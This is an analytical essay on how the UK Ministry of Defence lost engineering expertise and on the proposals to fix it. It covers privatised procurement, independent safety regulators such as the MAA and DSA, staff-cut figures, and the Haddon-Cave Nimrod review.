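Gray told MPs in 2023 that there was "not enough interest in taking enough risk". He said project management firms had claimed to be keen beforehand, but in the end would accept less risk than they had said. Gray ran the organisation and championed the plan, so this is not an independent account, and a competition on other terms might have gone differently. In 2009 he had already listed as a weakness of GoCos that they transferred relatively little risk, because it was hard to enforce performance targets on a contractor that was doing badly.

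The firms' caution is understandable. A company that accepts penalties for late or expensive equipment needs some control over the causes, and here the main cause was the Ministry itself. Its decision to slow work on the carriers cost about as much as twenty years of the £77 million dividend. A sensible firm would not accept liability for such decisions on those terms.

In April 2014 the Ministry turned Defence Equipment and Support into a "bespoke trading entity", which stayed in the public sector. It also hired private firms to improve its project management, personnel systems and management information, for about £250 million over three and a half years. Companies were willing to sell the Ministry staff, systems and advice, but it couldn't find one that would take responsibility for the results on acceptable terms.

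### Who checks the expert firm

Even a successful GoCo would have needed someone to write its contract and judge its performance. Gray accepted this, writing that the Ministry would have to create and keep a significant "intelligent customer" that could "properly task, interrogate and control the Go-Co". It would need its own technical expertise, financial skills and better cost estimators. The most ambitious plan for buying expertise from industry therefore included a stronger in-house team. The Ministry's experts would have checked the GoCo's experts, who would have checked the manufacturers, even though supporters justify buying expertise as a way to avoid the cost of duplication.

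Contracts for advice need the same kind of supervision, but a buyer that hires help because it lacks skill may also lack the skill to define good performance. In early 2015, after the Ministry had agreed the contracts for the £250 million of support, the National Audit Office was still urging it to set a baseline and measures for judging the firms' progress. Part of the firms' fees was supposed to depend on such measures.

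Conflicts of interest also limit the choice of firm. Gray did not think internal barriers within a company could manage them, so he wanted to bar the operator from bidding for any other Ministry contract. This would have ruled out manufacturers such as BAE Systems unless they gave up their main business with the Ministry. Gray expected the candidates to be large programme management firms, some of them foreign, which raised security questions. Such firms may be very good at running projects, but they did not design the aircraft. The argument that designers know their equipment best is a sound reason to listen to them, but it does little to support the GoCo, because Gray's rule would in effect have kept them from running it.

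The operator might not have brought many new people either. Gray noted that in some earlier GoCos the new management team included hardly anyone below board level. Most of the engineers would probably have been existing Ministry staff working for a new employer. The change might have helped to keep them, since a company could pay them more, but it would have added little engineering knowledge at the start.

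Gray himself has described how buying work more cheaply can destroy expertise. In 2023 he told the House of Commons Defence Committee about a vehicle company that moved the work of 300 computer-aided design engineers to India because it could halve its costs. Without junior engineers, he said, the country would have no experienced vehicle designers twenty years later. He was criticising the Treasury's idea of value for money, but a Ministry that buys in its engineering can lose expertise in the same way, as Haddon-Cave had warned about the armed services.

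### The missing subject

Taylor observed that safety receives "scarcely a mention" in Gray's review. Haddon-Cave, by contrast, argued that concentrating on projects had led the Ministry to neglect safety. Gray wanted stronger project teams and more power for finance staff, so his reforms would have reinforced some of what worried Haddon-Cave.

Part of the explanation is Gray's remit. He was investigating why new equipment arrived late and over budget, and he largely left aside the support of existing equipment for lack of time. The Nimrod safety case concerned an aircraft already in service. But his GoCo plan covered in-service support, so it would have changed an area he had not examined closely.

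Gray also recommended reducing, and perhaps abolishing, a sign-off process that covered safety. Before Defence Equipment and Support put a project forward for approval, specialists had to sign it off under several headings, including "Safety and Engineering". Gray wanted to cut this back because a separate team at headquarters scrutinised the same proposals. As he described it, that team looked at matters such as value for money, future plans and whether the evidence supported the business case. Some staff complained that the sign-off amounted to "checking homework rather than guiding thought", though a safety case reviewer also checks other people's work. Abolishing the sign-off would have left safety cases in place but removed one point at which a specialist outside the project team could object.

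The operator's fee would also have put pressure on technical decisions. Gray suggested rewarding the operator first for bringing in skills and systems, then for running projects more cheaply, and later for getting better value from the £12 billion. If the operator stood to earn £2 million for getting a helicopter into service on time, and one of its engineers decided that the gearbox needed three more months of tests, her managers would have a financial reason to hope she was wrong. A Ministry team leader with a deadline would also be tempted to overrule her, but with less to gain. The Ministry could write a safety measure into the operator's contract, but it would still need somebody who understood gearboxes to notice if her managers ignored her.

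### What its supporters can reply

Supporters can point to Gray's time running Defence Equipment and Support. Civil Service World's *MoD drafts in ex-defence equipment chief Bernard Gray to review procurement* reported that cost overruns fell from £4 billion to £50 million during his tenure. The GoCo was never set up, so it didn't cause the fall, and Gray himself stressed the defence cuts of 2010, which brought the programme back within its budget. By 2023 he thought the Ministry had returned to much the same position as in 2009. His record still suggests that a strong manager can achieve a good deal inside government when the budget balances.

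They have a better answer on safety, which is that late equipment can itself be dangerous. The Ministry planned to replace its Nimrod MR2s with a new version, the MRA4. The MRA4 ran late, so the Ministry kept the thirty-year-old MR2s flying for longer, which Haddon-Cave counted among the pressures on the Nimrod team. The RAF lost an MR2 over Afghanistan in 2006, the year the fleet had been due to retire.

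That is a serious argument for better project management, wherever the managers come from. But while a new aircraft is late, somebody still has to judge whether the old one is airworthy. Under Gray's plan, the project teams that supported aircraft in service would have moved into the GoCo, and the Ministry would have had to decide whether a private operator's employee could hold a letter of delegation.

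## The case for relying on independent regulators

If the Ministry had handed its project teams to a private operator, it would have needed someone outside the operator to check the operator's safety decisions. Supporters of independent regulation think project teams need the same outside check when officers and civil servants run them. A team with a budget and a delivery date has an incentive to believe its equipment is safe, however good its engineers are.

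After 1998 the Ministry grouped its staff by project instead of by function, such as engineering, and created about 100 project teams with great freedom to manage their own equipment. Haddon-Cave argued in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* that teams like these concentrate on finishing on time and within budget, so a department that relies on them needs stronger audits and reviews than it had before. The Ministry instead removed some of the layers of management that had provided these checks.

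A regulator also lets project teams share specialists, so that no team has to be expert in everything. But the specialists' time is limited. If a regulator employs five engineers with 28 useful hours a week each, they have 7,280 hours a year between them. Checking the safety cases of 100 teams, each with 100 hazards to check that year at 4 hours per hazard, would take 40,000 hours. The regulator could cover about 18 per cent of this work, by checking either 18 safety cases in full or 18 hazards in every case. The project teams would have to check the rest themselves.

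### Proposals before the Nimrod accident

The RAF had a strong internal check in the 1990s. Its Chief Engineer, who was responsible for the airworthiness of every RAF fleet, had a permanent audit team of a wing commander and four squadron leaders. But he also headed the chain of delegated authority that the team audited, so he was not an independent regulator.

After the Strategic Defence Review, a working group called AESOP (All-Embracing Safety Organisation Post-SDR) examined the Ministry's safety structures. Its members agreed on principles such as short lines of accountability and clear ownership of each risk, but not on an organisation to apply them. A draft of their final report, from about 2000, recommended a top-level Defence Safety Authority with overall responsibility for safety policy and standards. The Ministry did not set it up. The only concrete change Haddon-Cave could identify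 was that an official replaced a minister as chair of the department's safety committee.

In April 2002 the Ministry formed a Defence Aviation Safety Centre, but the centre could audit only the headquarters one level below it. Haddon-Cave thought this limit arose because the Navy and Army suspected the centre was the RAF's old flight safety inspectorate under a new name. That December the consultancy Advantage Technical Consulting told the Ministry that it did not consistently separate the people who made equipment safe from those who checked it. Staff disagreed about whether the "A" in ISA, the Ministry's abbreviation for an independent check on safety, stood for adviser, assessor, assurer or auditor.

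By January 2005 the centre itself was reporting that people saw the airworthiness regime as "a confusing and seemingly dysfunctional whole". It suggested a review that might lead to a Military Aviation Authority. In June the new Chief of Defence Logistics and the head of the branch responsible for airworthiness requirements asked the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff to consider one. A study team concluded in December that the Ministry did not need a stand-alone authority but should reconsider in two years. It preferred a "virtual" authority made up of existing bodies, not necessarily on the same site. Disputes over its leadership and terms of reference, among other things, delayed it.

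The RAF lost the Nimrod nine months after the study team reported, so a regulator set up in 2006 would have had little time to find the fault. BAE Systems and the project team had finished the safety case by the start of 2005. The AESOP proposal was the more important missed chance, because an authority set up in 2000 would have existed while they were writing the safety case. But AESOP had taken very little advice on airworthiness and does not seem to have treated it as a separate subject, so the authority it proposed might have paid more attention to workplace accidents and pollution than to aircraft.

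### Two new authorities

Haddon-Cave recommended a single regulator for all aspects of airworthiness across the three services and Defence Equipment and Support. The Defence Secretary agreed in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. The new authority began work on 1 April 2010, Australian Defence Magazine reported in *UK Military Aviation Authority takes charge*.

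Under the Ministry of Defence's *MAA charter*, the new Military Aviation Authority was "independent and autonomous" but remained part of the Ministry. Its head, the Director General, reported to the Ministry's second most senior civil servant. He attended the Ministry's safety board but was not formally accountable to it.

The Ministry created a Defence Safety Authority on 1 April 2015, about fifteen years after AESOP proposed a body with that name. The Ministry's announcement, *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*, traced the idea to Lord Levene's 2011 report on defence reform. The new authority absorbed the Military Aviation Authority and the Ministry's other safety regulators. It now regulates aviation, nuclear, maritime, land, explosives and fire safety, and also investigates accidents. Its Director General is directly accountable to the Defence Secretary.

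In 2018, NRI Digital's *Inside the UK DSA* quoted the head of the Defence Safety Authority as saying that this arrangement was meant to provide "separation among those who own risk". The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) protects the authority from "undue financial, political, or operational pressures" and requires the Ministry to give it sufficient resources.

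These arrangements separate the regulator from project teams and the heads of the armed services, but not from the Defence Secretary, who is also responsible for military operations and the defence budget. The charter requires the Director General to be a serving senior officer, who will know the services well but may have spent a career with the people he or she regulates. An officer who expects another military post afterwards could also hesitate to ground a fleet.

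### What a regulator checks

According to its website, the Military Aviation Authority's work starts with writing rules on flying, air traffic management, aircraft design and continuing airworthiness. If the Army fits an extra fuel tank to its transport helicopters, the project team and the manufacturer can both start from these rules.

Its certification staff then check new aircraft and major changes against a baseline of design requirements. If the fuel tank counted as a major change, they would examine evidence about it and could object if, for example, the manufacturer had used the old weight limit.

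The Military Aviation Authority also runs approval schemes for contractors, including one for companies that design military aircraft and equipment. Approval is a judgement about the company as a whole, so an approved company can still produce a bad fuel tank.

Once aircraft are in service, another group audits the units that fly and maintain them and the contractors that support them. It can't audit everything, so it collects information about risks to life to decide where to look. A unit that reports its problems honestly may therefore get more attention than one that hides them, so the auditors also need ways to find problems that units don't report.

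If auditors find a serious problem, the regulator can issue a notice requiring an improvement or prohibiting an activity. The Defence Safety Authority's latest *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) describes a case in which the Military Aviation Authority stopped all crewed flying at one RAF unit. This case is better evidence that an internal regulator will act against its colleagues than the glider audits are. But the report does not name the unit, so it may not have been a front-line one.

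The Ministry calls its system "Three Lines of Defence". The people who carry out an activity own and manage its risks, internal assurance staff check on them, and the Defence Safety Authority checks independently. The authority describes these roles as "complementary but not interchangeable".

The regulator therefore leaves most of the intelligent customer's work to the project team. It can set standards for the fuel tank and check some of the evidence, but the team still has to recognise what work is needed, specify and supervise it, and check the hazards that the regulator does not sample.

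### When an audit passes a bad safety case

Suppose an auditor checks the helicopter team's list of hazards. Every hazard has an owner, a SQEP engineer has signed every entry, and the safety committee has met on time. The auditor correctly reports that the team follows its procedures, and the team passes the audit. But its safety case is wrong, because one entry depends on mechanics in the field inspecting the pipe under the cabin floor, which they will not do.

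To find the mistake, the auditor would have to pick that hazard and follow the evidence to the people who do the inspection. The Chief Engineer's audit team had worked partly in this way, sampling actual work and decisions as well as examining procedures. A witness told Haddon-Cave that the team's size "allowed you to do a lot of digging". The Chief Engineer also held regular reviews at which he cross-questioned the officers in charge of each type of aircraft, who had to justify its airworthiness.

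Those reviews stopped after the Ministry abolished his post in 2000. Auditors still visited project teams between 2000 and 2005, but Haddon-Cave found that they tended to concentrate on process and procedure. Some people had thought the fuller audits added little value and that dropping them would save money. Checking signatures costs less than checking engineering, but it can leave an organisation not knowing whether its equipment is safe.

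In 2026 the Defence Safety Authority warned that people across defence still tend to treat governance activity and internal assurance documents as proof that they are controlling risks, although these "do not reliably predict safe outcomes". The same warning applies to a regulator's audits if they check only documents.

In 2014, an external audit panel found the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) an effective regulator and "fit for purpose". The MAA external audit panel (2017) brought together nine civilian and military professionals from bodies such as the Civil Aviation Authority and HSE. It met for five days, long enough to study how the regulator works but probably too short to check many of its engineering judgements.

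### The regulators' own staff

A regulator that does more than check signatures needs engineers, and it recruits them from the same limited supply as project teams and industry. The Defence Safety Authority's 2026 report gives no headcount or vacancy rate for its regulators, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much checking the regulators can do. The Authority mentions vacant posts at the Defence Fire Safety Regulator and says that it directs "limited resource" to the areas of greatest need. It also reports that the spread of small drones is putting disproportionate pressure on regulators, because many units that now fly them are unfamiliar with aviation rules and have weak internal checks.

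Drones show a problem with relying on regulators to fill gaps in project teams. Teams and units create more work for the regulator when they are less competent, and they are likely to be least competent when the Ministry is short of engineers everywhere.

The authority does publish figures for its enforcement actions. It began April 2025 with 35 open, then issued 20 and closed 11 over the next year, leaving 44 open. At that rate it would need four years to close those 44, even if it issued no more. These figures are only a rough guide, because the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2025) lists 39 open at the end of the previous year, while its next report starts with 35.

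A growing backlog could mean that the regulators are becoming stricter, or that those responsible for fixing the problems are slow to act. The authority says that many actions concern fuel and gas installations, which take a long time to fund and repair. One notice to the Navy's Afloat Support organisation has been open since 2021. The regulator can require a repair, but others must find the money and engineers. The authority also saw little collective action by the Ministry's senior safety committee in response to its 2025 report.

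### Comparison with the nuclear regulator

ONR is further from the people it regulates. The government established it as a public corporation in 2014, and it answers to Parliament through the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no nuclear projects of its own. Ministers have no responsibility for its regulatory decisions. *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), a review of the arrangement by the business and energy department (BEIS), describes this independence as particularly important because the government promotes both nuclear power and nuclear defence.

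The reviewers also found that ONR "is respected for its technical ability" and has a good record of making sure that industry operates safely. Their interviews with more than 40 outside stakeholders are good evidence of ONR's reputation, but weaker evidence that its technical judgements are right, which the reviewers did not set out to test. Officials from the two departments that oversee ONR supported the review, though an independent reviewer led it.

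The Ministry has its own regulator for defence nuclear sites, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (2025), part of the Defence Safety Authority. It authorises sites such as the Vulcan naval reactor test establishment at Dounreay in Scotland, in a process it calls "akin to licensing". Where the law exempts defence activities, the Ministry's policy is to have arrangements at least as good as the law would require, so far as practicable. The Office for Nuclear Regulation works alongside the defence regulator at authorised sites.

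The reputation of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) supports the case for independent regulators, but ONR requires operators to keep their own intelligent customer capability and does not try to replace it. A defence regulator modelled on ONR would therefore require project teams to have more engineers.

### The complaint about cost and delay

AIN's *Teething Troubles Beset New UK Military Air Safety Regime* (2014) reported that some aerospace managers were unhappy with the Military Aviation Authority's new, stricter regime, though they would say so only off the record. Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who led the authority, replied that Haddon-Cave had called for an independent regulator to improve safety culture and practice.

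A taskforce criticised regulation much more broadly in the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and said regulation was central to the country's decline in the field. A single defence project can face as many as eight regulators, with none in the lead. The taskforce argued that regulators often make costly decisions that are out of proportion to the risk.

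The taskforce wanted a Commission on Nuclear Regulation to make final decisions on major regulatory questions, and ministers, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable. It also proposed merging the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into ONR, which it expected to reduce duplication and improve technical capability. The merger would also move the regulator out of the Ministry, which supporters of independence should welcome.

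Defenders of the regulators can reply that the taskforce's summary does not estimate how much of the cost is due to regulation. It also blames indecisive government departments and an industry with little financial reason to cut costs. In 2009, Gray traced most of the delay in defence projects to the armed forces ordering more than the Ministry could afford, though he was writing about equipment in general. In 2022, BEIS concluded that the law's objectives for ONR remained appropriate and that no fundamental change would achieve them with less regulation. A regulator can also speed up its own work. ONR's *Annual report and accounts 2024/2025 published* (2025) lists new ways of giving permission for submarine dockings, intended to shorten timescales.

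None of this disproves the complaint. If eight regulators each ask for a slightly different analysis of the same hazard, engineers spend time on paperwork instead of on the hazard. The taskforce also observed that nuclear companies have little incentive to challenge disproportionate decisions. A customer without engineers would struggle to challenge them even if it wanted to, because it could not show that a cheaper solution was safe enough.

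The taskforce also wanted organisations to write safety cases for their own use, not as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Haddon-Cave similarly asked for "home-grown" safety cases. But if regulators examine fewer safety cases, the organisation that owns the risk has to find more of the mistakes itself. In defence, that organisation would often be the project team.

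## How much engineering expertise the Ministry lost before 2014

People who want the Ministry to employ its own engineers, people who would rather buy expertise and people who rely on regulators mostly agree that the Ministry used to have more engineering expertise than it does now. The three ways to check this are to count the staff, to count the engineers among them, and to look at what the engineers had the authority to do.

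The fall in the Ministry's headcount can be a poor measure of how much engineering expertise it lost. If the Ministry transfers a dockyard with 1,000 workers to a company, its headcount falls by 1,000, though perhaps none of those people ever reviewed a safety case. Abolishing the post of a senior engineer who questions every project team removes only one person, but may do more to weaken the Ministry's ability to scrutinise engineering work.

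### Staff numbers

The Procurement Executive was shrinking long before the reforms that Haddon-Cave criticised. It had 53,963 staff in April 1972 and 45,476 in February 1981, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament. Another answer, in Hansard's *Procurement executive*, puts the Executive's civilian staff at 46,966 in 1980 and 32,084 in 1989.

Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* gives staff figures for the Defence Logistics Organisation. The organisation sent its corporate plan to 43,000 staff in April 2000. By October 2004 it had 27,000, and a plan of June 2006 would have reduced that to 21,600 by March 2008. Haddon-Cave doesn't say whether these figures cover the same groups of people. If the Ministry moved whole units out of the organisation after 2000, part of the fall came from transfers rather than job cuts.

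Part of the loss was certainly policy. In September 2002 McKinsey recommended that the organisation cut its manpower by 20 to 40 per cent from its April 2002 level, and the Ministry accepted. Some of the lost posts were administrative. In 2004–05 the Ministry reported cutting about 700 posts by merging the corporate support of five budget areas.

The next big cut followed the defence review of October 2010, when the government announced that the Ministry would lose 25,000 civilian posts. The trade union Prospect called this one in three staff in *I'm not a number... I'm a defence engineer* (2011), although 25,000 is about 29 per cent of the 85,000 total it gives. Prospect also pointed out that the target was for headcount, so a manager who saved £1 million elsewhere, for example on energy, could not use the money to keep 20 engineers.

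The Ministry met the target. It employed 85,900 civilians in 2010 and 58,200 in 2015, according to the National Audit Office's *Reforming the civilian workforce*. UK Defence Journal's *MOD civil service shrinks by over half since 1995* has lower figures because it counts part-time staff as fractions of a full-time employee and leaves out civilians hired locally under separate terms.

| Group | Start | End | Change |
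|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement Executive civilians | 46,966 (1980) | 32,084 (1989) | −32% |
| Defence Logistics Organisation | 43,000 (2000) | 27,000 (2004) | −37% |
| Defence Logistics Organisation, planned | 27,000 (2004) | 21,600 (2008) | −20% |
| All Ministry civilians, full-time equivalent | 75,651 (2010) | 55,509 (2014) | −27% |

Multiplying these percentages together would be wrong because the groups overlap and the organisations changed. The totals also include many people who did not work in engineering. In December 1988, for example, the Procurement Executive employed 382 typists and 83 telephonists (Hansard, 1988), whose loss would not have reduced its engineering expertise.

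### How many were engineers

Few sources count the Ministry's engineers separately. The best figures are for "professional and technology officers", the civil service grades for engineers and other technical staff. In Hansard's *Staff losses*, a minister said their number fell by 37 per cent, from 23,400 in April 1983 to 14,700 in January 1988.

About two-thirds of the 8,700 kept their jobs but stopped being Ministry employees. The Ministry transferred 3,200 of them with the royal dockyards and 2,700 with the royal ordnance factories, which made weapons and ammunition. The remaining loss was 2,800, or 16 per cent of the staff it had not transferred. The minister attributed this partly to general staff cuts and partly to a failure to replace everyone who left in the normal way.

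Whether the transfers count as a loss of expertise depends on how engineers learn to judge other people's work. A dockyard engineer could do the same job for a new employer, and the Ministry could still buy his work. But the Ministry no longer ran the dockyards where its future reviewers might have learned how ships are repaired.

Trevor Taylor and Jim Campbell, a retired brigadier and chartered engineer, argued in *Challenges in the generation and support of front line forces* (2011) that thirty years of outsourcing research, development and manufacture had "seriously jeopardised" the Ministry's ability to decide what to buy and from whom. Most of the staff who had done such work themselves were in their fifties or older. Many of the others had become experts in the Ministry's procedures for monitoring contractors. Taylor and Campbell expected the Ministry to answer that training, recruitment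 from industry and secondments made up for some of the loss.

Taylor and Campbell were writing for a trade union, but they also quoted an engineering strategy that the Ministry's own Defence Equipment and Support organisation had drafted in July 2010. It forecast "a mass outflow of knowledge and experience" over the next 5 to 15 years as experienced engineers and technicians retired. Taylor and Campbell doubted that the organisation would find the money to carry out the strategy when it might have to cut its running costs by 30 per cent.

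The Procurement Executive's managers seem to have protected specialists in the 1970s. By its own figures, it lost 24 per cent of its industrial staff (craftsmen, apprentices and other manual workers) between 1972 and 1981, but under 5 per cent of its professional and technological staff.

The 1980s are harder to measure, because the 1988 figures don't give a profession for the top seven grades. Below those grades, the Ministry had 11,619 scientists and professional and technology officers in 1988, compared with 17,420 scientific, professional and technological staff of all grades in 1981, which would be a fall of 33 per cent. Counting everyone in the top seven grades, and all trainees and technical assistants, as engineers or scientists still gives a fall of 13 per cent. The true figure is probably between the two, though transfers between departments could have distorted the comparison.

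In 1989 a minister told MPs that the Procurement Executive's vacancies tended to be in fields such as electronics and information technology (Hansard, 1989). The Ministry planned to offer more flexible pay and to move much of the organisation to places where recruiting would be easier.

In January 1985, 23,645 of the Procurement Executive's 38,531 civilians worked in research and development, according to Hansard (1985). The Ministry later divided its research establishments between Dstl and QinetiQ, so some of this expertise moved to a company.

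The clearest evidence about engineers for the years after 2000 is a warning in the Defence Logistics Organisation's safety report for 2002. In it, the organisation's Director of Safety, Estates and Security described "an ever decreasing pool of suitably qualified and experienced personnel" as a recurrent theme. Haddon-Cave quotes no number to go with the warning. Still, it was specifically about these staff, and it came from an official in an organisation whose leaders were committed to saving money.

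After 2010 the evidence comes mostly from the trade union Prospect. Its *Defence skills chaos* reported, based on a Freedom of Information request, that spending on outside technical support had risen sharply as the Ministry cut its civilian specialists. Elsewhere Prospect put spending on external assistance at £600 million over two years and described this as buying back expertise that the Ministry had just made redundant. Some of that money probably paid for help that the Ministry would have bought anyway, so the figure is an upper limit on the cost of replacing the lost staff.

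Prospect's 2011 leaflet describes a study by Robert Wood, an engineer at the Defence Support Group, an agency of the Ministry, of whether the agency could test the Typhoon fighter's electronics itself. The manufacturer had supplied no documentation, so he based his proposal on reverse engineering. By his account, the price of the manufacturer's contract then fell by far more than the study had cost. But the agency regarded the study as a failure because the agency depended on the volume of work it won. His post would have looked like a poor investment to anyone deciding which posts to cut, though he had helped the Ministry get a better price from a company that otherwise had no competitor.

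Counting engineers would have been even harder after that. The union Prospect complained in *MOD fails to answer the skills question* that the Ministry had decided to stop asking staff to record their skills and qualifications. Without such records, neither the Ministry nor its critics can show whether it has enough engineers.

### The Strategic Goal

Much of the pressure to cut posts after 2000 came from one target. On 1 April 2000 the Defence Logistics Organisation committed to cutting its output costs by 20 per cent, or £1.863 billion, by 2005/06. Output costs are the costs of providing a given amount of support, such as keeping a certain number of aircraft ready to fly. General Sir Sam Cowan, who led the organisation, called this target the Strategic Goal.

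Such a saving need not do harm. The three armed services had each run their own stores and supply chain, and Haddon-Cave agreed that it made sense to combine some of them. But the goal came on top of two savings that the 1998 defence review had already imposed: a 3 per cent cut in the whole defence budget over three years, after inflation, and an assumed 3 per cent efficiency gain by the Ministry in each of four years.

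The Ministry deducted these savings at the start of each year, before anyone had made them. Suppose a project team needs £100 million a year to support its aircraft. The Ministry assumes a 3 per cent saving and gives it £97 million. If the team finds only £1 million of real efficiencies, it is £2 million short and has to drop something. It can hardly drop the repairs that keep aircraft flying this week, but it can drop a study of why fuel seals are leaking more often, and nobody will notice for years. A former team leader told Haddon-Cave that it was "a heinous crime to go above your resource totals".

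The Defence Logistics Organisation's safety report for 2003 said that a lack of funding had prevented some modifications that would have improved airworthiness, but maintained that the aircraft were still airworthy.

By the middle of 2002 the organisation had launched more than 900 cost-reduction initiatives. With nearly half the time gone, they had saved only 5.6 per cent, about a quarter of the goal. McKinsey calculated that every day of delay cost £1.7 million and recommended the manpower cut as part of its recovery plan. That recommendation is the most direct link between the Strategic Goal and lost posts.

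Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, took over in September 2002. He told project teams to cut the total cost of their equipment by 10 per cent by March 2004 and another 10 per cent by March 2005, and to find ways of reaching 30 per cent before March 2007. British forces were already in Afghanistan and invaded Iraq six months after he arrived. Pledger later told Haddon-Cave that he had never seen a clear plan for reaching the goal and had "no idea" whether the organisation could do it.

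Cowan said the 20 per cent figure came "entirely from me" and could have been 15 or 25. He thought his experience and earlier work on the defence review supported it, but he had not tested how realistic it was. Haddon-Cave concluded that it was "more a product of expedience than analysis". He noticed it matched the shortfall that had built up in some of the old logistics budgets.

Cowan also admitted that he had made no overall assessment of how the goal might affect safety. He explained that the organisation would assess the risks of each proposal when it came up, and that at the outset nobody knew what all the proposals would be.

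That is a reasonable way to assess a single change, but not many changes that affect the same people. Suppose 10 of the 900 initiatives reach a project team's safety engineer, and each takes two hours of her week in meetings and reports. Each would make little difference alone, but together they would take 20 hours, about half her working week. Haddon-Cave rejected Cowan's reasons on similar grounds, arguing that a goal of this size would obviously divert time and attention from safety, whatever the individual measures turned out to be.

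The Ministry's rules did not require an overall assessment at the time. The nuclear licence condition on organisational change came into force in April 2000, the month Cowan announced his goal, but the Ministry had no equivalent rule until 2006. Haddon-Cave thought common sense should have been enough. None of the 12 main risks that the Defence Logistics Organisation listed in 2003 concerned safety or airworthiness.

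Cowan denied that setting up the organisation had directly caused any cuts in manpower or budgets. He pointed out that he had inherited unfunded commitments from the 1990s and spent his time in post asking the Ministry for more money. Haddon-Cave did not accept this, though his chapter does not show how many posts were lost to the Strategic Goal and how many to earlier cuts.

### What engineers could no longer do

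Haddon-Cave listed ten "retrograde steps" taken between 1998 and 2007 that in his view weakened the airworthiness system. Few of them would show up in staff totals, because several changed only a chairman's rank or who someone reported to.

He gave the most weight to the RAF's abolition of the post of Chief Engineer in 2000. The Chief Engineer was a three-star officer (an air marshal) who reported on every fleet to the Air Force Board, the RAF's governing body. Under him, if a non-engineer filled a post in the management chain, the RAF strictly required qualified engineers in the posts directly above and below. A technical warning therefore had to pass through at most one non-engineer before it reached someone who understood it.

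The second step was the loss of the Chief Engineer's cross-questioning reviews. Cowan remembered them as "grand theatre" because of the gap in rank between the Chief Engineer and the officer who had to answer to him. Haddon-Cave thought this was the point, since officers who expected such questions prepared for them. One former official said that "you would get skinned alive" if you didn't know exactly what was happening to your fleet.

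The method depended heavily on the person asking the questions. Haddon-Cave praised two Chief Engineers by name, both distinguished aviation engineers who took a personal interest in airworthiness. A less capable officer could have held the same meetings and learned little.

The third step was a slow decline in the status of the group that monitored the airworthiness of fixed-wing aircraft. The Chief Engineer used to chair it, followed by a two-star officer and, from 2000, a one-star officer. A group captain, one rank lower, chaired its meeting in January 2004, and the next chairman was a pilot with no engineering background. That year its members seriously discussed whether the group still had a purpose. The Nimrod team leader, whom Haddon-Cave criticised over the safety case, was among those who successfully argued for keeping it.

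The fourth step did the most direct damage to the Ministry's ability to notice that it needed engineering work. In 2004 the Defence Logistics Organisation merged its technical support for land, sea and air into one body and cut staff. Before then, the RAF had its own analysts, who searched maintenance records for trends in faults, which can reveal problems such as a gradual rise in fuel leaks. After the merger, project teams had much less help of this kind. They did not have the staff to do the analysis themselves and could not afford to buy it, even if a company with the right knowledge existed.

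The fifth step was a general downgrading of engineering skills. Fewer engineers reached the top ranks of the RAF. In a trial that began in early 2005, the RAF abolished the post of senior engineering officer at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base. It restored the post in April 2007, after the accident inquiry recommended that it consider doing so. Some officials had come to think that many posts no longer needed an engineer, since industry was doing more of the support work and the armed forces wanted people with business and financial skills. Haddon-Cave called this view "mistaken and blinkered".

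The change affected who managed the Nimrod team leader. He was a qualified aeronautical engineer, but his immediate superior was a navigator in 2002 and 2003, then a supply officer, then a pilot, and an engineer only in 2005. Haddon-Cave wrote that such managers could not realistically have second-guessed how the team leader managed airworthiness.

The Chief Engineer's old rule might have allowed any of these three appointments, provided there was an engineer at the next level up. But the two-star officer at that level had about 25 project teams under him and many other duties, so he could not supervise each leader personally. The Ministry also let the team leader act as his own project engineer, so one person was responsible both for delivering on time and for objecting if the work was unsafe. Few people above him had the time and knowledge to check his work.

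The remaining steps took away other sources of advice and supervision. The Defence Aviation Safety Centre, which absorbed the RAF's flight safety inspectorate in 2002, gave air bases less support. In about 2005 the RAF dispersed its Role Office, a headquarters group that analysed trends in incidents and audited bases, partly because a merged headquarters had to shed 1,000 people to fit on its site. Staff at Kinloss did not seem to know where the office had gone. In April 2005 the Ministry removed the two-star officer from the chain of letters of delegation, a change it later reversed.

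One of the ten steps was largely averted. Officials proposed abolishing the post of the RAF officer who led on engineering policy, but he and his superior blocked the proposal for some time. The last step was a change of attitude, in which senior staff came to treat airworthiness as one part of a general category of safety, health, environment and fire. Cowan told Haddon-Cave that it was "a subset of general safety". Officials whose experience was mostly of workplace safety might not have seen why aircraft needed their own specialists.

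Haddon-Cave conceded that it was difficult to identify the effect of any one of the ten steps. The removal of the two-star officer, the dispersal of the Role Office and the trial at Kinloss all came in or around 2005, when the Nimrod safety case was already complete. They may have made its faults harder to discover, but they can't have caused them. The earlier steps, especially the loss of the Chief Engineer and his reviews, are more likely causes.

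His list also deals almost entirely with RAF aircraft, so it can't show whether engineers lost as much authority in the teams that supported ships and armoured vehicles.

### When the decline began

Haddon-Cave dated the start of the decline to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. He called the 1990s regime under the Chief Engineer a "high-water mark" and probably a "golden period" for airworthiness. His evidence is the testimony of many people who worked in that regime, its clear lines of authority, and documents recording what the Ministry dismantled afterwards. The testimony is first-hand, but people were recalling events from ten years earlier, and some had been senior figures in the system they praised.

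Campaigners who run a website on military airworthiness say that Haddon-Cave was wrong by more than a decade about when the failures began. In *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, they trace the failures to a policy that the RAF's head of supply developed in 1987 and issued in January 1988. They say the policy saved money at the expense of safety and ran down the airworthiness system throughout the 1990s, under the same Chief Engineers whom Haddon-Cave admired. They also say that internal audits regularly reported the damage, and that Haddon-Cave received this evidence and ignored it.

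They also argue that the rules already required the Ministry to maintain a safety case for the Nimrod continuously. The team leader should therefore have inherited one, they say, but he had to commission it because his predecessors had let the work lapse. If that is right, the Ministry had stopped doing an important engineering task before the reorganisation began.

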